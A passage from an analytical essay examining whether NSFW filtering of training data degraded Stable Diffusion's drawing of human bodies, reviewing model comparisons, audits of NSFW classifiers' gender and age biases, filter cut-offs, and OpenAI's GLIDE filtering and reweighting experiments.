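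The Algorithmic Bridge says instead that the company removed modern artists' names from the image labels but kept the artworks. It offers no evidence, and Mostaque's explanation accounts for the same symptoms. A name that rarely occurs in the encoder's training data will have little effect in a prompt, whether or not anyone removed it from the image labels.

Mostaque's explanation doesn't fit version 2.1 very well. That version has the same encoder as 2.0, yet Stability AI said that it brought back many of the old prompts and was much better at various art styles. Unless the company was exaggerating, the encoder can't be the whole reason for the lost styles. The filter's cut-off of 0.1 could easily have removed a lot of Western painting and fantasy art, since both contain many nudes. The extra training for 2.1 could also have improved how the denoising network used the new encoder. The encoder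 is still the better explanation for the loss of individual artists' names, such as Rutkowski's.

### Measurements of versions 1, 2 and XL

Most formal comparisons of these versions do not measure anatomy. Wu and colleagues, for example, generated 74,020 images with versions 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, to study unsafe content, stereotypes and how easily software can recognise the pictures as fake. The average share of unsafe pictures fell with each version, from 0.209 to 0.144 to 0.113.

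The study's results on stereotypes may include a side effect of filtering. Version 1.5 drew cooks as men 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for version 2.1. Over ten occupations, the average gender imbalance rose from 0.417 to 0.456, where 0.5 means that every picture for a given job shows the same gender. A filter for sexual images could cause such a shift if it removes more pictures of women than of men. The new text encoder could also have caused it, and the study does not separate the two effects.

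The GenEval benchmark checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, lists overall scores of 0.43 for version 1.5, 0.50 for 2.1 and 0.55 for SDXL. Version 2.1 was better than version 1.5 at following simple instructions, but GenEval doesn't measure whether the people in a picture have correct anatomy.

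Andreou and colleagues had trained annotators score how realistic the body looked in about 30,000 generated images, ignoring the face and background. Five annotators scored each image. The researchers then trained a program to predict those scores from the image and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the body in it. To compare models, they gave each one 100 prompts for difficult poses and generated 20 images per prompt. Higher scores mean more realistic bodies, and the average score was −0.45 for version 1.4, −0.25 for 2.1 and 0.92 for SDXL.

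Stable Diffusion 2.1 spent more than 90 percent of its training under the strict filter, yet it drew slightly better bodies than the unfiltered 1.4. This counts against the idea that filtering did lasting damage, but the test did not include 2.0, so it doesn't show whether filtering harmed that model. Version 2.1 also had a newer encoder, so an unfiltered 2.1 might have scored higher still.

The scoring program is also imprecise. Given two pictures and the option of a tie, it agreed with the annotators in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for PickScore, a general measure of which pictures people prefer. The researchers also removed NSFW pictures before scoring, which probably excluded more of the pictures from 1.4, including any good nudes. Either problem could explain the gap of 0.2 between 1.4 and 2.1. SDXL has a much larger lead, but even the best of the five models tested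 was not good at drawing bodies by 2024 standards, since the people in Li and colleagues' study found something wrong with nearly every body SDXL drew.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI promised realistic hands and faces, which it called a common weakness of other models. The model was released on 12 June 2024, and users soon found that a simple request for a woman lying on grass could produce a heap of limbs.

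In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion on the model's download page, DIOcheng reported trying many ways to get a normal picture and failing, though SDXL had done it very well. Others added examples. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* describes pictures of people with three legs and of arms that merge into legs. Nearly everyone agreed that the model was very good at lettering.

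Posts like these show that a failure happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. People share the worst pictures because they are funny. One user in the download-page discussion said about half of the humans came out decent, while another, quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024), got one decent image in 20. Stable Diffusion 3's failure rate on MagicBench was 73 percent, which is between the rates these users reported and about the same as SDXL's. *IMAGINE-E* tested only a few prompts, but it found deformed hands and feet in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. People rated the model's human bodies at 6.46 and FLUX.1's at 8.12.

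These results suggest that Stable Diffusion 3 was about as bad as SDXL on ordinary pictures of people and much worse on certain poses. One user in the discussion similarly noticed that people who stood facing the camera came out well, while profiles and other poses did not.

Many users blamed the NSFW filter. The research paper states that before training at scale, the company used "NSFW-detection models to filter for explicit content" and also removed near-duplicates and images with low aesthetic scores. The paper doesn't give a cut-off or the number of images removed, so the filter could have been as strict as the one for 2.0 or as lax as the one for 2.1.

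Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a site where people share customised models, was the best-known supporter of this view. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, he wrote that the model drew anatomy badly because Stability AI was protecting itself from liability. He had made the same complaint about SDXL six months earlier, arguing that a model that never learns to draw genitals will also draw odd fingers, because the same weights affect both. This is possible, but Maier offered no test of it. His business also depended partly on people who wanted to make pornography. 404 Media's reporter did not know whether the users were right, and Stability AI did not answer the request for comment.

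SDXL is a problem for this theory if Stability AI filtered the model's training data, as Maier said. SDXL drew the woman on the grass well and came first in the Amazon comparison, far ahead of the unfiltered 1.4. If its data was not filtered, SDXL doesn't contradict the theory, but Maier's explanation of its fingers is wrong. Stability AI never disclosed how it filtered the data for SDXL, though Wu and colleagues suspect that it used something like the filter for version 2.

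### Other explanations for the bodies on the grass

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had safety measures besides the filter. In the FAQ of *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI mentions "embedded safeguards" and says it trained the model to resist attempts to create unsafe content. This suggests that the company altered the model after the main training, perhaps with concept erasure. A change meant to block sexual pictures could also affect pictures of a woman lying down, much as erasing Van Gogh affected the styles of other painters.

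Some user reports fit this idea. One user complained that a picture fell apart as soon as the prompt came near a subject that a safety team might dislike. 404 Media reported that others got better results by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt. If Stability AI had trained the model to spoil pictures close to sexual content, steering away from that content would help. But the negative prompt might also just push the model towards clothed people in ordinary poses, which it drew better anyway. Stability AI has not said what the safeguards were, so safety training remains only a reasonable suspicion.

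The model's size may have mattered as well. Stable Diffusion 3 uses an autoencoder whose latent has 16 channels, meaning 16 numbers for each position in the grid, and Stability AI credited this with the promised improvement in hands and faces. The extra channels preserve more detail, but the research paper explains that they also make the denoising network's task harder, and that larger networks should benefit more from them. The largest model in the paper has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), whereas Medium has 2 billion. The paper describes one filtering step for all the large-scale training, so if the largest model drew people lying down well after training on the same data, the filter could hardly be the main cause of Medium's trouble with them.

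Captions are another possible cause. Stability AI replaced half of the original training captions with descriptions by CogVLM, a vision-language model. In a test, this raised the GenEval score from 43.3 to 49.8 percent. The researchers kept the other half because they worried that the image model might lose the ability to draw concepts that CogVLM could not recognize. A captioner that wrote "a woman on grass" for every picture of someone lying, sitting or crawling would give the image model little information about how those poses differ.

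A few users reported problems that filtering out sexual content would not explain. One posted images of living rooms with many errors and found SDXL much better at furniture. Another replied that Stable Diffusion 3 needed long, detailed descriptions and posted a better prompt, but the first user still found the furniture wrong. Most people in the discussion thought the model was excellent at everything except humans. Still, if it was also unreliable with furniture, there may have been problems in its general training, which people notice first in images of bodies.

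The model card for Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* lists a billion images for the main training, 30 million attractive images for fine-tuning, and another 3 million that taught the model which pictures people prefer. Any of these stages could have favoured upright portraits over people lying on the ground.

Stability AI linked the Stable Diffusion 2.0 filter to a shortage of people in the training data, but for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it confirmed only that a filter existed. Users have guessed that this later filter caused the deformed bodies in images of people lying on grass, but several other guesses fit the facts about as well.

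### What the company said about version 3.5

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024 and announced it with a picture of a woman lying on grass, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024). In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company conceded that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations" and said it had spent the intervening months on further development instead of a quick fix.

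The announcement doesn't explain what was wrong with the old model. It describes technical improvements, including a step added to the network to keep training stable. For the new Medium, the company also changed the architecture and training procedure and increased the number of parameters from 2 billion to 2.5 billion. The announcement doesn't mention a looser filter, although the company had announced one for 2.1.

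On MagicBench, Stable Diffusion 3.5 failed on human anatomy about 12 points less often than Stable Diffusion 3. If the company did not change the filter, better engineering produced that gain, and the filter was at most part of the original problem. But the company may have loosened the filter without saying so. It had faced years of criticism over the sexual images its models could produce, including images of children, so it had good reason to keep quiet about putting nudity back.

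### Retraining by users

Mostaque intended 2.0 as a starting point, comparing it to a pizza base that people could top as they liked. He told critics that they could add NSFW images back by fine-tuning. Like OpenAI, he reasoned that adding something to a model is easier than taking it out. A group called Unstable Diffusion acted on this suggestion and planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions.

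Much of the community seems to have stayed with version 1. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* tested three popular customised models in 2023. One of them, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, was based on version 1.5, and another, Epic Diffusion, was a blend of several version 1 models. Their makers may have preferred how version 1 drew bodies, but they may equally have wanted its artist styles or the many prompts and add-ons that already worked with it.

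Concerns about the licence disrupted work on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium before users had learned much about the model. On 17 June 2024, five days after the release, Civitai banned the model and everything derived from it. Maier feared that Stability AI, or a future owner, could use the licence to claim fees on customised models or force people to take them down. He then joined the makers of two other popular tools to start the Open Model Initiative, a project to build open models without such terms. Stability AI had switched to a new licence by early July.

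Even a successful repair would have left the cause of the failure unclear. If a hobbyist fine-tuned the model on 50,000 nudes and it then drew people on grass correctly, the nudes might have supplied something that was missing, or the model might just have needed more people in unusual poses. To tell these apart, the hobbyist would have to fine-tune a second copy on 50,000 pictures of clothed gymnasts, dancers and sunbathers, and see whether it improved as much.

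### Later open models

Black Forest Labs said in 2026 that it also removes nude and pornographic images from its training data. Its FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, had a lower failure rate for human anatomy on MagicBench than any of the Stable Diffusion models. The company may not have filtered that model's data in the same way. If it did, a model trained with a strict nudity filter can still draw bodies better than the Stable Diffusion models do. FLUX.1 might have drawn them better still without the filter, but outsiders can't check because the company has not released an unfiltered version.

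The Chinese open model HiDream-I1 is a closer parallel to 2.0 because its developers also used LAION's NSFW classifier. According to *HiDream-I1* (2025), they removed the images it flagged, then screened the rest for visual appeal, watermarks and technical quality. Stability AI set the classifier's cut-off at 0.1 for 2.0, which struggled with people, and at 0.98 for 2.1, which was meant to fix that. The HiDream-I1 paper doesn't give a cut-off, so a user can't tell which of those two filters its filter resembles.

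## Audits of what the filters remove

Stability AI said its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, but it didn't say which people or how many. LAION's classifier is public, though, so outsiders can run it on harmless pictures and see which ones it would remove.

### Three classifiers and 34,000 harmless pictures

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, 2024) tested three classifiers that developers have used on real datasets or models: NSFW-CNN, LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's output checker. NSFW-CNN is a conventional image-recognition network that scores a picture on five categories. The researchers counted a picture as flagged by NSFW-CNN if its "porn" score was above 0.7, and as flagged by LAION's classifier if its "punsafe" score was above 0.7.

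The researchers tested the classifiers on 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which was gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a standard research dataset. Earlier annotators had labeled the people's apparent gender, and the researchers used only pictures where everyone had the same label. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures without people from a dataset called PASS. They treated all of these pictures as harmless, so they counted every flag as a false positive. The table gives the share that each classifier flagged.

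| Classifier | PASS (no people) | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's classifier | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

(The paper prints 0.397 percent for NSFW-CNN on PASS, but its own count of 10 pictures works out at 0.09 percent.)

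LAION's classifier flagged nearly a fifth of the GCC pictures of women but only one picture without people. Using it to filter the GCC pictures would have reduced the share showing women from 36 to 32 percent. These results make it more plausible that filtering contributed to Wu and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew more male cooks than version 1.5, though the new text encoder could still be responsible.

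The audit's cut-off of 0.7 lies between the 0.1 that Stability AI used for version 2.0 and the 0.98 it used for the last stage of 2.1. A lower cut-off removes more pictures, so the filter for 2.0 would have removed at least 18.5 percent of these pictures of women, and possibly far more, while the filter for 2.1 would have removed at most 18.5 percent.

Some of these flags may be correct by LAION's own standard. *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, the supplement to the paper by Schuhmann and colleagues, explains that LAION collected about 682,000 training pictures in five categories and counted "sexy" as NSFW, along with "porn" and "hentai" (pornographic anime). A classifier trained this way should flag a lingerie advertisement. NSFW-CNN also has a "sexy" category, but the researchers ignored it, which may be why that classifier flagged so few women. LAION's definition is a less convincing explanation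 for the results on MSCOCO, where its classifier still flagged women six times as often as men.

### Which people and which scenes

LAION's classifier flagged pictures of young adults most often. In GCC, it flagged 12.3 percent of pictures of people aged roughly 15 to 29, 3.5 percent of those aged 30 to 64, 1.2 percent of children and none of the 223 pictures of older people. According to the paper's text, this classifier flagged children most often, but the paper's table shows that Stable Diffusion's checker did, at 9.1 percent. This may be because the checker becomes stricter when a picture resembles a child. Many of the children the classifiers flagged were babies in nappies or without clothes.

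LAION's classifier also flagged 8.4 percent of the GCC pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9 percent of those with darker skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the lighter group had about eight times as many pictures. The two groups may also differ in age and gender, which seem to matter more.

Among the flagged pictures, the researchers found women playing sports, eating and posing for the camera. The few men often looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. NSFW-CNN tended to flag pictures of hands and of people eating, while Stable Diffusion's checker wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

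The researchers hid random patches of each picture and recorded how the score from LAION's classifier changed, to find out which parts raised it. The face mattered most in almost every picture. In one, a woman's face raised the score even though a man beside her had much more bare skin. Exposed skin had some effect, but apparently a smaller one.

How filtering affects a model's ability to draw anatomy depends on what the classifier reacts to. If it reacts mainly to bare skin, the model loses the pictures that show how bodies fit together, but if it reacts mainly to young women's faces, many of the lost pictures will be portraits and fully clothed women, which teach a model much less about hips and shoulders. The evidence about faces comes from only a few example pictures, and the audit gives no error rate for sports or for any particular pose. A researcher could measure the rate for poses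 fairly easily by running LAION's classifier on MSCOCO, which labels the positions of people's joints, and counting how many pictures of people lying down, bending or doing handstands it removes at a cut-off of 0.1.

### How many images each cut-off removes

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that LAION recommends a cut-off of 0.5 for the classifier's score. At that setting, the classifier flags 2.9 percent of the English-language part of LAION-5B and 3.3 percent of the multilingual part, according to Beaumont's *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets* (2022). LAION (2024) lowered the cut-off to 0.45 for the safer of its two Re-LAION-5B releases, which removed 3.0 percent of the original dataset. The lower cut-off made almost no difference to the share of images flagged, so there can be few images with scores between 0.45 and 0.5.

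For the other release, LAION removed images that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious keywords in their captions, which amounted to 1.1 percent of the dataset. LAION chose 0.95 because the great majority of the suspected child abuse images it had matched scored above 0.99. It describes 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, although it mentions 92 samples below that level in the same announcement. Even a lax cut-off would have caught most of the abuse images that investigators already knew about.

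At 0.45, the classifier flagged only 3 percent of LAION-5B, so it can't have wrongly removed more than about 3 percent of the harmless images. That limit is hard to reconcile with the GCC result unless many of the flagged images were harmless pictures of women. If one image in ten showed only women and the classifier flagged 18.5 percent of those, those flagged images would make up 1.85 percent of the dataset, well over half of everything it flagged. The GCC rate may simply be too high for LAION-5B.

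Neither publication gives the share of LAION-5B that scores above 0.1, the cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The closest substitute comes from *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of filtering image datasets. The project retrained LAION's classifier with a slightly different design and ran it on 40,000 random images from Common Crawl. The retrained classifier flagged 7.2 percent of them at a cut-off of 0.3, 9.1 percent at 0.2 and 14.4 percent at 0.1.

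Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5 percent of the same images as sexually explicit. Even if the retrained classifier scored all of those above 0.1, at least 10.9 percent of the images scored above 0.1 but were not flagged by Google. So about three-quarters or more of the images that a cut-off of 0.1 removes are harmless by Google's standard. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.6 percent relative to Google, but these shares imply a rate of at least 11 percent under the usual definition.

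LAION-5B could look rather different, because LAION had already discarded the images that didn't match their captions. Stability AI also applied its filter to a selection of visually attractive images from LAION-5B, which may show people more or less often than the whole dataset does.

The same problem affects the figure from *Haste Makes Waste?*, which reports that a cut-off of 0.2 keeps more than 90 percent of LAION-Pop. That dataset has only about 600,000 images, chosen for high resolution and popular subjects. The same cut-off would remove a larger share of LAION-Pop than of LAION-5B if those subjects include many glamorous photographs of celebrities, and a smaller share if they are mostly landscapes, animals and famous buildings.

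Filtering can also remove very little. For the training set described in *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) removed every image that any of three NSFW detectors flagged, as well as LAION images missing from the safer version of Re-LAION. They accepted some false positives to miss fewer unsafe images, but still removed only 2.1 percent of 121.1 million images. There was probably less to remove than in a raw web collection, because most of the images had already passed a minimum standard for looks and resolution, and some were AI-generated from prompts without unsafe content.

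Finding out how many of the removed images were harmless requires inspecting them, even when the removal rate is low. *mOSCAR* (2024), which presents a dataset of web pages with text and images, inspected 1,000 removed images and judged 63.4 percent to be NSFW. The other 36.6 percent were apparently harmless, though some may have been removed only because they shared a page with a flagged image. An inspection of 1,000 kept images found no NSFW content. *mOSCAR* combined two detectors because one was gender-biased and the other often flagged pictures without people.

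### From a small error rate to a large loss

The table shows how much it matters when a filter's mistakes fall mostly on one subject. It uses an invented collection of a billion images, of which 3 percent are explicit. Of the 970 million harmless images, 270 million show people. The filter wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless images, and 80 percent of the images it wrongly flags show people. The table then repeats the calculation with an error rate of 1 percent.

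| Invented example | 10% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images removed | 97 million | 9.7 million |
| Of these, images of people | 77.6 million | 7.8 million |
| Share of harmless images of people lost | 29% | 2.9% |
| Share of other harmless images lost | 2.8% | 0.28% |

The rate at which a group's harmless images are wrongly removed is the overall error rate multiplied by the group's share of the errors and divided by its share of the harmless images. Images of people make up 28 percent of the harmless images but 80 percent of the errors, so they are wrongly removed at nearly three times the overall rate.

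Both error rates are realistic. At an error rate of 10 percent, the filter removes up to 12.7 percent of the collection, depending on how many of the explicit images it catches. *DataComp* found 14.4 percent at a cut-off of 0.1. At an error rate of 1 percent, the filter removes up to 4 percent, compared with the 3 percent that LAION's classifier flags at a cut-off of 0.5. The figures for people are guesses, but the audit by Leu and colleagues suggests that the mistakes of LAION's classifier could be even more concentrated, since it flagged hundreds of pictures of women and only one picture without people.

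If so, a developer who lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 might go from losing a few percent of the harmless pictures of people to losing a quarter or more. This fits Stability AI's account of version 2.0 but doesn't confirm it.

### Losses from quality filters

Safety filters are only one reason some people are scarce in training data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) studied a quality filter that developers apply after the NSFW filter. It discards images that CLIP rates as a poor match for their captions. The researchers applied it to CommonPool, the DataComp project's collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs, where the standard setting keeps the best-matching 30 percent.

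Hong and colleagues used the pictures, captions and source websites to infer who or what each image showed. The filter they audited was more likely to discard data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and it favoured Western countries over others. Some of the groups it discarded most often were already rare in the unfiltered collection. They didn't measure whom the NSFW filter had already removed, but they note that it may have its own biases.

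For LAION-5B, a similar caption-matching filter removed about 90 percent of the candidate images, far more than any plausible NSFW cut-off would. If a model trained on LAION-5B rarely draws older women, the caption-matching filter is therefore at least as likely a cause as the safety filter. It can't explain why Stable Diffusion 2.0 might draw people worse than 1.5 did, because the training images for both versions had passed through it.

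*Who's in and who's out?* also estimated what the NSFW filter had missed. About 130 million of CommonPool's pairs, or 1 percent, came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. They got through even though the DataComp researchers had used a strict cut-off of 0.1 and a caption filter. The estimate is based on the websites, so some of the images may be harmless. Still, it suggests that a filter can remove many harmless pictures and leave a lot of pornography behind.

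### Missing images and missing abilities

An audit can show which images a filter would keep out of a model's training data, but not what the model would fail to learn without them. Leu and colleagues reasonably argue that biased classifiers could lead image generators to produce fewer women, but they didn't train a generator to check.

Even in the harsher version of the invented example, 192 million harmless images of people remain. If the filter removed 29 percent of every pose, 71 of every 100 handstands would remain, and the model would train on each of them more often in a run of the same length. It might draw handstands just as well. But the same total loss could include 95 of every 100 pictures of a rarer pose, such as a person lying on their back in swimwear, and very few portraits. The model would then have to generalize from other pictures to draw that pose. Whether it could do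 so depends on training and can't be determined by counting deleted images.

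## Developers' comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI published two comparisons of models trained with and without safety filtering. Both used GLIDE, the diffusion model the company built before DALL·E 2.

### GLIDE without people

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) presents a model with 3.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI kept private because it would have made convincing deepfakes and disinformation much easier to produce. The company instead released GLIDE (filtered), a smaller model with 300 million parameters, after removing images of people, violent objects and two hate symbols from the training data.

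To build the people filter, the researchers labelled several thousand random images by whether they contained a person. They turned three crops of each image into vectors with CLIP's image encoder, averaged the vectors and trained a classifier to detect people from the averages. They set its cut-off to miss fewer than 1 in 100 pictures of people. When they ran it on 1,024 other images, they found no people in the ones it would have kept.

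A check of that size can't rule out that the filter missed about three pictures in every thousand. OpenAI started with several hundred million captioned images and kept about 67 million, so as many as 200,000 of the images it kept could have shown people. Even so, the released model never drew a recognisable human in the researchers' tests, which included prompts written to defeat the filtering.

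OpenAI intended to remove the filtered model's ability to draw people, but the model was also worse at things OpenAI had not tried to remove. The researchers compared it with GLIDE (small), which had the same size and training settings but learned from the company's full internal dataset. GLIDE (small) was much better at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew an "orange triangle" and a "recycling symbol" more faithfully.

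Nichol and colleagues think the filtered model drew symbols badly because it was trained on less data. That may be right, but its training images also came from largely different sources, so filtering was not the only difference between the two models. The hate-symbol filter could have contributed too. It was trained on pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag, so it may also have removed other bold, flat graphics by mistake. A third model, trained on 67 million randomly chosen images, would have helped to separate these causes. The usual image-quality scores were no help, because their prompts often involve people and OpenAI published no scores for the filtered model.

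Removing people did not eliminate gender stereotypes. The filtered model drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

### The same dataset with and without the filter

OpenAI used filters to remove sexual and violent images from DALL·E 2's training data. They removed about 5 percent of the data, mostly harmless pictures. To check the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered data. The comparison was properly matched, although OpenAI apparently trained only one model of each kind.

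When asked for explicit or graphic content, the filtered model drew less of it, as intended. It also responded differently to harmless prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022) reproduces OpenAI's pictures for another prompt, "military protest", with the company's caption that the filtered model "almost never produces images of guns".

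It is unclear whether the missing guns are a side effect or something OpenAI meant to remove. The company describes its target as graphic violence, which would not include a soldier holding a rifle at a protest. But it built these filters in much the same way as those for GLIDE, and its search for violent images for GLIDE had started with words such as "weapon". If its labelled examples of violence included ordinary pictures of guns, the loss was partly deliberate.

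The filter was presumably not meant to remove female executives. OpenAI suggests two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased against women. The second suggestion fits what Leu and colleagues found for LAION's classifier, though OpenAI used its own classifiers.

OpenAI measured the filters' effect on the data by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The captions provided a separate check because the filters used only the images. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, and "man" became 6 percent less frequent.

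These figures confirm the direction of the change, but they look too small to explain its size. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to 48 percent of their combined uses. If women made up 30 percent of the CEOs drawn by the unfiltered model and 5 percent of those drawn by the filtered one, the filter would have had to keep pictures of female CEOs about one-eighth as often as pictures of male CEOs to produce that drop through the data alone.

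The shift towards men is believable, especially since the caption counts support it, but "almost only men" is a weak basis for estimating how large such shifts usually are. OpenAI doesn't report how many images it generated or what share of them showed women. The filter may have removed an unusually large share of the relevant pictures, OpenAI may have looked at only a few images from each model, or the second training run may have happened to favour men more strongly.

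A model that draws a man for "a ceo" may still draw a woman well for "a female ceo", so the shift is not the same as an inability to draw women. OpenAI reports no test of this. It also reports nothing on anatomy, although this pair of models was well suited to testing it. Even in such a test, badly formed fingers might have been hard to spot, because the original GLIDE drew its pictures at 64 by 64 pixels before enlarging them.

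The amount of data removed seems to be a poor guide to the damage. In a separate experiment, OpenAI removed near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. It worried that this would hurt the model, since pictures of the same clock showing different times could help a model learn to draw the time. But human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. Near-duplicates are the easiest images to do without, so removing a different quarter could still do harm. A general preference test could also easily have missed a decline limited to pictures of clocks.

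### Captions, prompts and apparent bias

Researchers say a model amplifies bias when it exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of this effect comes from an unfair comparison. Captions often mention gender when it is unusual for a job. In the training data for Stable Diffusion, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender, so it more closely resembles the captions for male mechanics.

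To measure the effect, the researchers generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts and 500 images per prompt for each occupation. They defined amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. If women appear in 25 percent of the training images of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones, $A$ is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The researchers then made the captions and prompts more alike and measured amplification again.

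| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification because many of those captions specify a gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

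This objection does not undermine OpenAI's main result, because OpenAI compared two models with each other rather than a model with its training data. Both models received the same prompt and had learned from the same kind of captions, so a mismatch between captions and prompts would have affected both and can't by itself explain why the filtered model drew fewer women.

The objection matters more for the caption counts. The counts of "woman" and "man" cover only captions that mention gender, but a model given the prompt "a ceo" probably relies more on pictures whose captions don't mention it. The filter could have removed a quite different share of those pictures, which may partly explain why the counts fit the CEO result so loosely.

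The choice of prompt also matters. When Seshadri and colleagues asked for "a portrait photo of an attorney", 9.4 percent of the pictures showed women, compared with 65.1 percent for "a photo of an attorney at work". OpenAI's two models might have differed much less on "a ceo at work". Seshadri and colleagues also found that when a caption specified a gender, Stable Diffusion drew it correctly 98 percent of the time, which supports the distinction between what a model draws by default and what it can draw.

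A fair comparison also needs the same settings for generating the pictures. Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, in which the program estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

A larger guidance scale $s$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that bias grew with the scale in small models trained on deliberately biased datasets. A model could be less biased than its training data at low guidance and more biased at high guidance.

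When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers, the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, depending on the number of denoising steps. OpenAI states that its two models had the same hyperparameters, but it doesn't list the settings it used to generate the pictures. It would have had little reason to change those settings between models.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that five models, on average, showed a higher proportion of men in various jobs than the US workforce has. This comparison with the real world is little evidence of what filtering does, because the web images used for training may have shown too many men before any filtering.

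### Giving the remaining images more weight

OpenAI tried to fix the imbalance without putting the removed images back. It adapted a method from an earlier paper. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover et al., 2019) used a small, balanced dataset to correct a larger, biased one. OpenAI's task was easier because it still had the full unfiltered dataset to compare against.

First, OpenAI took equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. Most images occur in both datasets, so the classifier can't usually be certain. But if the filter has removed many pictures of women, a picture of a woman is more likely to come from the unfiltered set. The classifier's estimate then gives each remaining image $x$ a weight:

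$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

The lower-case $p$ stands for how common such an image is in each dataset. The two ratios are equal because the classifier trained on equal numbers of images from both. If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

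During training, the program multiplies the error on each image by its weight. With accurate weights, the average error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{filtered}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfiltered}}[\ell(x)]$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the error on image $x$. In principle, the model then learns as if it were training on the unfiltered data.

OpenAI's example of cats and dogs shows how the weights work, here with 100 of each before filtering.

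| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Estimated chance of coming from the unfiltered set | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight per image | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, and the two groups have equal influence again.

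The method fails if the classifier learns exactly which images the filter keeps. Each of the 75 remaining images was one of 200 before filtering and is one of 75 afterwards, so each would get the same weight, 75/200, and cats would still count for twice as much as dogs in total. The method works only if the classifier treats a remaining dog as typical of all dogs, including those the filter removed. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would pick up only broad categories.

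OpenAI then fine-tuned its filtered model with these weights. It reports that the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples found earlier, but gives no figures for the generated pictures. It also counted the words in the training captions, weighting each word by its image's weight, and found that the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 percent of their original values.

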